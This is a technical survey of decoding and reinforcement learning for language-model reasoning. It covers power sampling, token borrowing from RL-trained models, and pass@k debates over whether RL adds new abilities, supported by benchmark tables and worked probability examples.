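*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from self-consistency level off early in modern models and sometimes reverse with many samples. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science questions it tested, because more samples reinforced a wrong answer the model already favoured. Overriding the vote, as answer confidence would on the problem about glasses, can correct such errors but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts corrections and new errors separately, since overall accuracy shows only the difference between them.

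## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning can better sampling recover?

Chain-of-thought decoding found right answers that base models seldom gave first. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes models give such answers far more often. Many researchers suspect it does this mostly by sharpening the base model's distribution, that is, moving probability towards texts that were already fairly likely. (Whether RL can also add abilities is a separate debate, which depends on what large numbers of samples contain.) If sharpening accounts for most of the gain, a decoder that sharpens the same distribution should come close to RL without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling.

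### Sharpening whole texts

Power sampling aims to draw each text y for a prompt x with probability

π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α ÷ Z(x),

where α is a number above 1 and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Karan and Du used α = 4 for reasoning problems. If one text was twice as probable as another, it becomes 16 times as probable. The calculation uses no correct answers, no reward and no second model.

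A temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but one token at a time. At each step it adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a token and then raises the total to the power. Power sampling raises each text's probability first and adds up afterwards. An example adapted from Karan and Du has three possible texts, with p(ab) = 0.44, p(ba) = 0.28 and p(bb) = 0.28. With α = 2, the first token gets these weights:

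| First token | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44 | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.44² = 0.194 |
| b | 0.56 | 0.56² = 0.314 | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 |
| Share of texts that open with a | 44% | 38% | 55% |

Low temperature favours b because b is the likelier first token. Power sampling favours a because it leads to the most probable whole text.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) use a toy case in *Scalable Power Sampling* to show why power sampling could help with reasoning. An imaginary model has to work out 2 + 2. In 40% of cases it starts with a plan, and then it answers correctly 95% of the time. In the other 60% it guesses, and is right 55% of the time. Plain sampling therefore gives the right answer 71% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 raises this only to 74%, because the model then guesses in 84% of cases. Power sampling with α = 4 raises it to 86%,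 because a plan followed by the right answer is the most probable complete output.

The toy model is an unusually favourable case for power sampling because it has only one way to write out the plan. A real model can word the same solution in thousands of ways, each with a small share of the probability, and power sampling penalises solutions whose probability is spread out like this.

### Redrawing the end of a text

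Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between two probabilities, so Z(x) cancels. The decoder starts with a draft, picks a position at random, keeps everything before it and redraws the rest at a low temperature. It accepts the new version with probability

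min(1, (p(new) ÷ p(old))^α × q(old) ÷ q(new)),

where q(new) and q(old) are the probabilities of drawing the new and old endings in this way. If it rejects the new version, it keeps the old one and tries again from another position. The ratio of the q's corrects for the fact that some endings come up more often than others in the redrawing.

In the example with a and b, suppose the decoder redraws the whole text by plain sampling. With α = 2, the formula simplifies to min(1, p(new) ÷ p(old)). The decoder always accepts a move from "ba" to "ab", but accepts the reverse move only 64% of the time. In the long run, 55% of its texts open with a, which is the correct share. But if the decoder keeps the first token of "ba" and redraws only the second, it can never reach "ab". In an answer of several hundred tokens, a redraw that starts at a random position will seldom start early enough to change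 the approach.

Karan and Du's decoder builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens, because starting from a complete long answer would take far too many attempts. After adding each block, it makes ten attempts to improve the text so far. For answers of average length on their mathematics test, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as plain sampling.

### Temperature does much of the work

Karan and Du compared power sampling with an RL version of the same model, trained on mathematics problems. They used the MATH500 mathematics problems, 164 short Python problems called HumanEval, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the following accuracy, in per cent:

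| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After RL on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, RL added 28.9 points to the score from plain sampling, and power sampling recovered 25.2 of them, or 87%. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 19.4 points with no extra compute. Power sampling recovered 5.8 of the remaining 9.5 points, or 61%. The 61% figure better measures what power sampling contributes, because hardly anyone would solve mathematics problems by sampling at a temperature of 1.

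Power sampling beat the RL model on programming, but that model had trained only on mathematics. Some other comparisons favor power sampling even more. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, RL raised the MATH500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling scored 73.2% on HumanEval, but low temperature alone scored 58.5%, so the RL run was a weak baseline.

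Power sampling also had some effect on ordinary requests, such as writing an email. AlpacaEval 2.0 tests such requests by having a judge model compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen2.5-7B won 7.1% of comparisons with plain sampling, 5.3% at low temperature, 8.6% with power sampling and 7.6% after RL. With Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling.

Karan and Du also measured how probable the MATH500 answers were under the base model, averaged over their tokens. Power sampling produced more probable answers than plain sampling, and the RL model's answers were concentrated among the most probable. The sharpening theory predicts this pattern. The RL model's answers were only slightly longer than the base model's, averaging 671 tokens against 600, so the training had not changed the model's behaviour much on these problems.

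### Harder problems and stronger training

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and more thorough training. They added problems from AIME, a much harder American school competition with 30 problems a year. They kept Karan and Du's α, number of blocks and number of attempts, and allowed every method up to 8,192 tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

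| Test | Base model | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
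| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained 2.35 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, or 18 to 27% of RL's gain. On AIME, it had no real advantage over greedy decoding, which needs only a single pass. Small differences on AIME mean little because each problem is worth 3.3 points and the greedy figures come from one run. But RL led power sampling by 6 to 14 points in all four AIME comparisons.

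The MATH-500 gains are much smaller than Karan and Du's 25 points, partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. The fair comparison is with the 5.8 points that Karan and Du gained over low-temperature sampling. The two papers still differ greatly in the share of the RL gain recovered, and the RL training probably explains much of that difference. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' RL model wrote 6,504 tokens per answer, twice as many as the base model, and used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. A decoder that searches for the base model's most probable texts is unlikely to produce answers like these.

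Power sampling also made some long answers worse. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Once a model has started repeating itself, each further repetition tends to be very probable, so a method that favours probable text can favour repetitive answers.

Where power sampling improved accuracy, it did so by solving the same problems more reliably rather than by solving new ones. In eight runs on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, power sampling solved 400 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. Two problems were solved only by power sampling, and ten only by ordinary sampling.

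### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find which token choices made the RL model better. They ran the RL and base models together on the same text as it was generated. The decoder sampled from the base model as usual unless the two models' most probable tokens differed, in which case it used the RL model's top token.

The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base Qwen3-4B scored 10.0%, the RL model 19.3%, and the base model with borrowed tokens 18.4%. Borrowing therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain across the three pairs of models.

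This decoder helps diagnose what the training changed, but it can't replace the training, because the RL model has to run at every step and its tokens reflect what it learned. As with the expert model in DExperts, success is therefore weak evidence about what the base model could do alone.

The 4% figure also understates the RL model's help. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RL model chose roughly 250 tokens in each, and the base model continued from text that included them. As in Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with chess, knowing which few choices to change can take most of the skill. The experiment does show that the base model could write the other 96% of a good answer, including most of the calculations, once something else made the decisive choices.

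A decoder might be able to locate those choices without the RL model. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to find the positions where the two models' distributions differed most, using almost only measures of the base model's confidence. It ranked such a position above an ordinary one about 97% of the time. But knowing the positions was not enough. Applying power sampling only at the positions the classifier picked scored 9.8% on AIME, no better than the base model's ordinary 10.0%. Another test used the RL model to find the disagreements but chose the base model's top token at each one. It scored only 14.7%, even with some help from the RL model's usual first word.

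### One opening word

The first word was "Alright" in all 1,920 of the combined answers, and the RL model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", then sampling the rest as usual, raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 13.2%. That increase is 35% of the gain from RL. The borrowed tokens that came later added another 5.2 points.

The 35% figure is rough. The base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, even though the RL model normally continues that way. Still, the result fits what Wang and Zhou found when they varied the first token.

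Forcing a word is the same technique as prefill, and it needs no second model at inference. But the researchers used the RL model to find which word to force. The choice may also depend on Qwen3's pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Sophie Wang, Amil Dravid and others that describes "Alright" as a cue from that data. If that is right, forcing "Alright" may do little for a base model trained on other text.

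Imitating the RL model's other habits by rule lowered accuracy. It fell to 4.5% when the decoder forced "Wait" at places where the models had tended to disagree, and to 0.3% when it forced "Wait" after an "Alright" opening. In one of the successful combined answers, the RL model had inserted "Wait" just after a total, and a check for double counting followed. A fixed rule inserts the word even when there is nothing to check. Pause words were also a small part of the help. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

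### Do the samplers reach their target?

Poor results from power sampling could mean that the power distribution is a bad target or that the decoder fails to sample from it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) found evidence of both problems.

Metropolis-Hastings explores by sometimes accepting a less probable ending. But the probabilities of two long endings can easily differ by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, and raising that ratio to the fourth power makes it e⁸⁰. Talwar and colleagues ran 400 steps and found that, with a high α, the decoder accepted almost only more probable endings and then got stuck. Sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many drafts at once and copies the promising ones, lost diversity instead. With 64 drafts, a handful soon carried almost all the weight, and the final drafts shared only six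 distinct beginnings.

If the samplers mostly search for probable texts, a plain search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N, which here means generating several answers at a temperature of 0.25 and keeping the one that the model itself makes most probable. They also tried a version with 16 drafts that keeps the four most probable after every 64 tokens and copies them. Accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, was:

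| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-N by total probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N with selection every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power sampling (sequential Monte Carlo) | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |

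The version with regular selection scored within a point of power sampling for all three models, but it is nearly a power sampler itself because it copies and drops drafts in much the same way. Ordinary best-of-N recovered about half of power sampling's advantage over low temperature for the base model and all of it for the instruction-tuned Qwen. On the science questions, ordinary best-of-N scored slightly higher than power sampling for every model, but neither improved much on low temperature.

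Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by training models towards the power distribution. In the earlier formula for the ideal result of RL with a penalty, p(y | x) × e^(R/β) ÷ Z(x), setting the reward R to β(α − 1) log p(y | x) gives p(y | x)^α, rescaled. The target of power sampling is therefore the distribution that RL would ideally produce if the reward were based only on the text's own log-probability, regardless of whether the answer is right.

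With α = 4, this training gave the instruction-tuned Qwen the best scores of any method: 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on the science questions (low temperature had reached 35.1%). Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on mathematics, worse than with the sampler. The base Qwen model collapsed into answers that were far too short. The samplers had avoided this collapse only because they never came close to their target.

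Training with lighter sharpening (α = 1.5) made the instruction-tuned Qwen more likely to solve a MATH500 problem at least once in a large number of attempts, whereas stronger sharpening made this less likely. Talwar and colleagues take the increase as a sign that mild sharpening brings out solutions the model knew but rarely produced. However, they report it for only one model and one test, and some of it may come from the lower temperature, since the trained model also samples at a temperature of 1/α. Because the training changes the weights, the result is at most indirect evidence about decoding.

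### Better samplers

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) accept that the original sampler explores badly and try to repair it in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper. They point out that a random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so redrawing from there changes details but keeps the same approach. Their decoder more often redraws from positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. To check that such positions matter, they redrew the endings of MATH500 answers 16 times from each of several positions. When they redrew after large jumps, the number of different final answers was 63% of the number of redraws, compared with 47% after small jumps.

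The change raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 73.1% with random positions to 79.0%. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-8B's base model scored 6.4% at low temperature, 9.5% with random positions and 10.3% with the new method. Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with best-of-N, which used about the same number of tokens and selected answers by average log-probability. Their method scored higher than low-temperature best-of-N in five of six tests.

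These results are more favourable to power sampling than those of the two October papers, but they contradict them less sharply than the headlines suggest. In Talwar and colleagues' figures, ordinary best-of-N scored below power sampling for a base model on MATH500, and Zhou and colleagues' matched comparison used base models. The AIME results are harder to reconcile. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored about 20% on the 2024 and 2025 problems without power sampling, so the two studies started from very different levels. The studies also used different prompts and token limits, and the 2024 problems were public well before the model came out. A gain from 6.4% to 10.3% may come largely from problems the model would also have solved with a better prompt.

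Ji and colleagues avoid the accept-or-reject procedure. They prove that power sampling's weight for a token equals its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor that depends on how concentrated the probability of its continuations is. Their decoder estimates this factor from eight trial continuations for each of eight candidate tokens. Talwar and colleagues object that the most probable trial dominates such an estimate, making the method another search for probable text. The decoder works well in practice. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% on MATH500 and took an average of 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's procedure. With the larger base model Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 74.8%, compared with 68.2% at low temperature.

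In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) save time by leaving unchanged any block in which the model was confident throughout. They report running up to 12.6 times as fast as the original method. They also scored 75.8% on the same mathematics test, but that was the best result from several settings. When they repeated the experiment with eight random seeds, the improvement in accuracy held up on mathematics but not on programming or science.

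Majority voting is a simpler alternative to power sampling for problems with short answers. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, a majority vote over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH500, which beat both power samplers and was about level with the 78.5% from RL. Choosing the best of 32 samples by the model's own probability scored only 68.4%, so on this test agreement between samples was a better guide to the right answer than the probability of any one sample. Voting uses more tokens than power sampling and works only when answers can match, so it is little help with an essay or an email.

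### When a probable answer is a right one

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out exactly when more sharpening helps. Let P be the chance that power sampling answers a given question correctly, assuming that it samples perfectly. Then

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones, both measured under the current power distribution. If P is 0.5 and δ is 1, raising α by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. If δ is −1, it takes away the same amount. As α grows without limit, only the most probable text survives, and the model's answer to the question is then always right or always wrong.

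Length can make δ negative. Suppose that a wrong guess has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, and a right solution has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. The model is much more confident at every step of the solution, but the guess as a whole has a probability of 0.35 and the solution only 0.05. Setting α = 4 raises the odds in favour of the guess from about 7 to 1 to about 2,600 to 1. Wang and Zhou had the same problem when they chose paths by total probability, and it explains why the base Qwen model collapsed into short answers. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short answers, which is consistent with best-of-N doing better when it uses the average.

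High probability is therefore a useful sign of correctness when the alternatives are complete solutions of similar length and the model already solves the problem fairly often. Most MATH500 problems meet these conditions for the models in these studies. High probability is misleading when a short guess, an endless repetition or a common mistake is more probable than a sound solution. This may be what happens on AIME, or the decoder may have failed to find the probable solutions. Measuring the probability the base model assigns to the RL model's AIME answers, as Karan and Du did for MATH500, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

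The relation between probability and correctness also varies between questions in the same test. Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 MATH500 questions at five values of α from 1 to 16. The best result on one question came at α = 16, while accuracy on another was already perfect at α = 2. Using α = 4 for every question scored an average of 17 percentage points lower than using the best value for each, and using α = 2 scored 13 points lower. With so few questions and only 16 answers per random seed, some of that gap is due to chance in which value scored best.

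Calculating δ for a new question requires knowing which answers are right, so Xiao and colleagues' decoder uses agreement among sampled answers as a substitute. It adjusts α according to whether the answers that agree are also the more probable ones. When most of the samples share a mistake, this rule can sharpen the distribution towards that mistake.

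## If one sample in many is right, does the model have the ability?

In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base Qwen3-4B model solved 10.3% of 120 AIME problems with one attempt each, and its RL version solved 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% at least once and the RL version 61.4%. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about what such results mean. Some conclude that RL only makes a model do more often what it could already do. Others object that a right answer somewhere among 256 attempts is poor evidence of an ability.

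### Counting any success

These figures use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Nobody knows p, so evaluators draw n answers (at least k), count the c right ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

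where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no right one. Suppose that 2 of 10 answers are right and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them use only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This estimator is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. Simply putting p = 2/10 into the first formula gives 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

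The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while its RL version solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the RL version averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL version still solves only one.

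### The argument that RL adds no abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in almost every comparison they made. They tested base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and publicly released RL versions of them on the same mathematics problems, without worked examples. They sampled 128 to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. The RL versions led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures gave similar results.

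They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Scores are in per cent:

| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, another RL version of this model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL increases the frequency of solutions the base model already produces but loses some of the rare ones. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions raised pass@k at every k.

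A common RL method, GRPO, gives a reason to expect this. It samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model therefore learns only from problems it already solves some of the time.

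### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A base model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and pass@k counts it anyway. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if the reasoning was also right. An eight-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. The base Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RL version on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. By the stricter measure, the RL version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. It had little advantage on two easier sets, and none on a set with many physics questions.

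Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 school problems and to five of the six AIME 2024 problems.

It is hard to judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, and one of them reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then in effect adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is right, so whether a reader accepts the solution depends on how strict they are. Wen and colleagues' result is good evidence that RL makes sound reasoning more common on hard problems, but it does not show that the base model never reasons soundly on them.

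### Problems the first model never solved

The best evidence that RL can add an ability comes from puzzles that no model had seen before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. For one type of puzzle, the instruction-tuned model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After RL, it solved nearly all of them.

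Pass-or-fail rewards alone did not work, for the reason that Cai and colleagues give. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, then switched to pass-or-fail rewards once a few complete solutions had appeared. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to almost 100%. The first model's zero successes in 12,800 attempts are still compatible with an average success rate of about 1 in 4,300, so we cannot rule out that it occasionally wrote a solution. But "elicitation" would be a very loose description of such a change. The partial credit also gave the model guidance that a pass-or-fail verifier does not. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier project, ProRL, in which prolonged training improved results on puzzles that the base model did poorly on.

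Sometimes a model can produce the parts of an ability but can't judge when to use them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The base model could write every arithmetic pattern the puzzles needed, but it very rarely wrote the right pattern for a given puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. RL taught a small model to use a pattern that the researchers had removed from the training data.

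In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve, then continued with RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had not solved in 256 attempts, but failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

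Some of that movement is probably due to chance. A problem with a true success rate of 1.2% has about a 5% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and if it did, it would very likely be solved in the next 256. Running the starting models a second time would show how many of the 226 they would have solved anyway.

### The results of 2026

Most studies from 2026 find that ordinary RL mainly raises reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong under greedy decoding before RL and right after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time on average, so correct solutions were not rare before RL. Longer training modestly improved reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) states without qualification that RL does not expand what a model can do, but its evidence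 is a drop from 20 to 19 problems solved out of 30, with 64 samples per problem.

Training can make some problems newly solvable even when the total number of solvable problems falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number stopped being solvable. They attribute this loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem with a success rate of one in eight has a pass@256 of almost 1, so further training on it cannot raise that score but still makes the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no successes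 so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

Scale may matter too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper takes the early rise as a sign that training unlocked dormant abilities, but some of it could come from the model learning to finish its answers and format them as required.

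Tool use is another possible exception, because a model that searches for information can build on what it finds. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions that needed two searches, with the second depending on the first. At k = 64, RL raised the number solved from 77 to 81 out of 100, with five gained and one lost. Questions with two independent searches also gave five gains and one loss, making ten gains and two losses in total. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the effect is probably real but small. On mathematics, which this training did not cover, the model gained three problems and lost three.

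These studies support Yue and colleagues' description of ordinary RL with pass-or-fail rewards, but not the broader claim that RL cannot add abilities. Models most clearly gained abilities when researchers gave them partial credit or worked solutions for problems they could not solve alone.

### What blind guessing would score

Guessing also scores higher as k grows. Picking at random from m possible answers gives a pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so m is 1,000.

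| Attempts (k) | Four-option question | AIME problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 99% | 1.6% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 6.2% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 23% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64% |

On four-option questions, pass@16 therefore reveals almost nothing about a model. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem for their AIME curves, and that many blind guesses would solve about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as their RL version solved. They tried to remove the problems that the model could guess, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. Zhang and colleagues' 61% at k = 256 is far above the 23% expected from guessing.

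Some of Cai and colleagues' figures are below what random guessing would score. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts before their training and 20.0% after it. Wen and colleagues trusted this model to judge competition mathematics, so it is unlikely to be worse at the subject than random guessing. It also scored only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on length, probably kept it from giving a final answer. If training fixed such a problem, the model would appear to have gained a new ability.

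Real models don't guess blindly, so they can score higher or lower than the table suggests. A model that keeps repeating one number does worse. A model that can narrow an AIME answer down to 50 equally likely candidates, but can't solve the problem, has a pass@256 of 99.4%.

Luck rarely produces a correct long program or computer-checked proof, because many choices must all be right. The crossover that Yue and colleagues found on programming tasks is therefore harder to dismiss than the one on AIME. But luck can still produce a very short proof, or a program that passes a handful of yes-or-no tests.

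### Who picks out the right answer

If one answer in 1,000 is right, something has to select it from the rest. Information theory measures that selection in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Selecting an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so selecting the right answer here takes about 10. When evaluators calculate pass@k, they use an answer key or another verifier to select it, so those 10 bits come from outside the model.

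The significance of 10 bits depends on the task. Specifying one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers also takes 10 bits, so if a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, the answer key has done all the work. Now take a proof of 300 tokens, written with a vocabulary of 100,000. Specifying one such text takes about 5,000 bits. Suppose that 2^1,000 different texts would count as valid proofs. A typist who hits tokens at random would then need a selection worth about 4,000 bits. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs only 10, so it has supplied the other 3,990. In general, the model's contribution beyond chance is

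log₂(p_model ÷ p_chance),

where the two p's are the success rates of the model and of random choice. A success rate of one in 1,000 can therefore be strong evidence about a proof and no evidence at all about a three-digit number.

Selection can also come from inside. Majority voting, answer confidence and power sampling all rely on the model's own outputs or probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report enough to compare inside and outside selection on the same 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems. Averaged over the four competition years, accuracy in per cent was:

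| Model | One answer | Majority vote over 16 | Any of 16 right, according to the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| After RL | 19.3 | 25.8 | 40.0 |

For both models, voting added 6.5 to 7 points, about a third of the gain from using the answer key to pick out correct samples. The model and its decoder can be credited with those points because voting did not use the answer key. The rest of the gain depended on the key, which a person with a new problem would not have.

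Inside selection is limited because an answer that appears once in 1,000 samples will nearly always lose a vote. The model may still recognise that answer as right when asked to check it, which would also be evidence of knowledge. If the user has a good set of tests for a program, outside selection is sensible, but the success is then due to both the model and the tests.

### A random typist with a perfect checker

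With enough attempts, even a random process can look capable if a checker picks out its correct answers. A program that chooses tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will produce any given 20-token answer about once in 10^100 attempts, and a perfect checker will accept it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts.

The same problem undermines any definition of ability that allows unlimited attempts, including the one Zhai and colleagues start from. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has a nonzero chance of solving. Under plain sampling, that share is 100% for every model, provided the right answer fits within the length limit, because no token has a probability of zero. Truncated sampling can lower the share, but the result then depends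 partly on the decoder. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accordingly treats pass@k as only one measure of what a base model supports.

The typist example is a reason to run controls. One control is to put a weaker model through the same procedure, with the same prompts, verifier and number of attempts. Much of the 3,990 bits in the proof example goes into writing well-formed mathematics, which a weaker model might also manage. If the weaker model succeeds about as often, we learn little about the stronger one from the result.

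Another check is a chance baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the formula for guessing gives the expected score. For open answers, an evaluator can mark the model's answers to each problem against the key for a different problem, which shows how much the numbers it gives most often would score by luck. Requiring repeated success also helps rule out guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that random guessing on a five-option question gets ten out of ten right about once in ten million tries.

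The number of attempts also has to be fixed in advance and be the same for every model, because otherwise an evaluator can always get a success by sampling more. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, from k = 1 to 256 attempts, because the two ends can move in opposite directions. Models given the same number of attempts may still use different numbers of tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the RL model's answers were twice as long as the base model's, so the base model could have made about 512 attempts with the tokens the RL model used for 256.

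## Why does decoding sometimes fail although the model holds the knowledge?

A decoder works only with the probabilities that a model computes for a given text. It can reweight them or search through them, but it cannot reliably find the right answer if they don't distinguish it from wrong ones. Suppose a user asks for a name, and the model gives the right name a probability of 0.001, the same as each of 999 wrong names. Greedy decoding has no basis for picking the right name, and sampling picks it once in 1,000 draws on average. Raising the probabilities to a power leaves them equal. A rule that reliably picked the right name would need information from somewhere else, such as an answer key.

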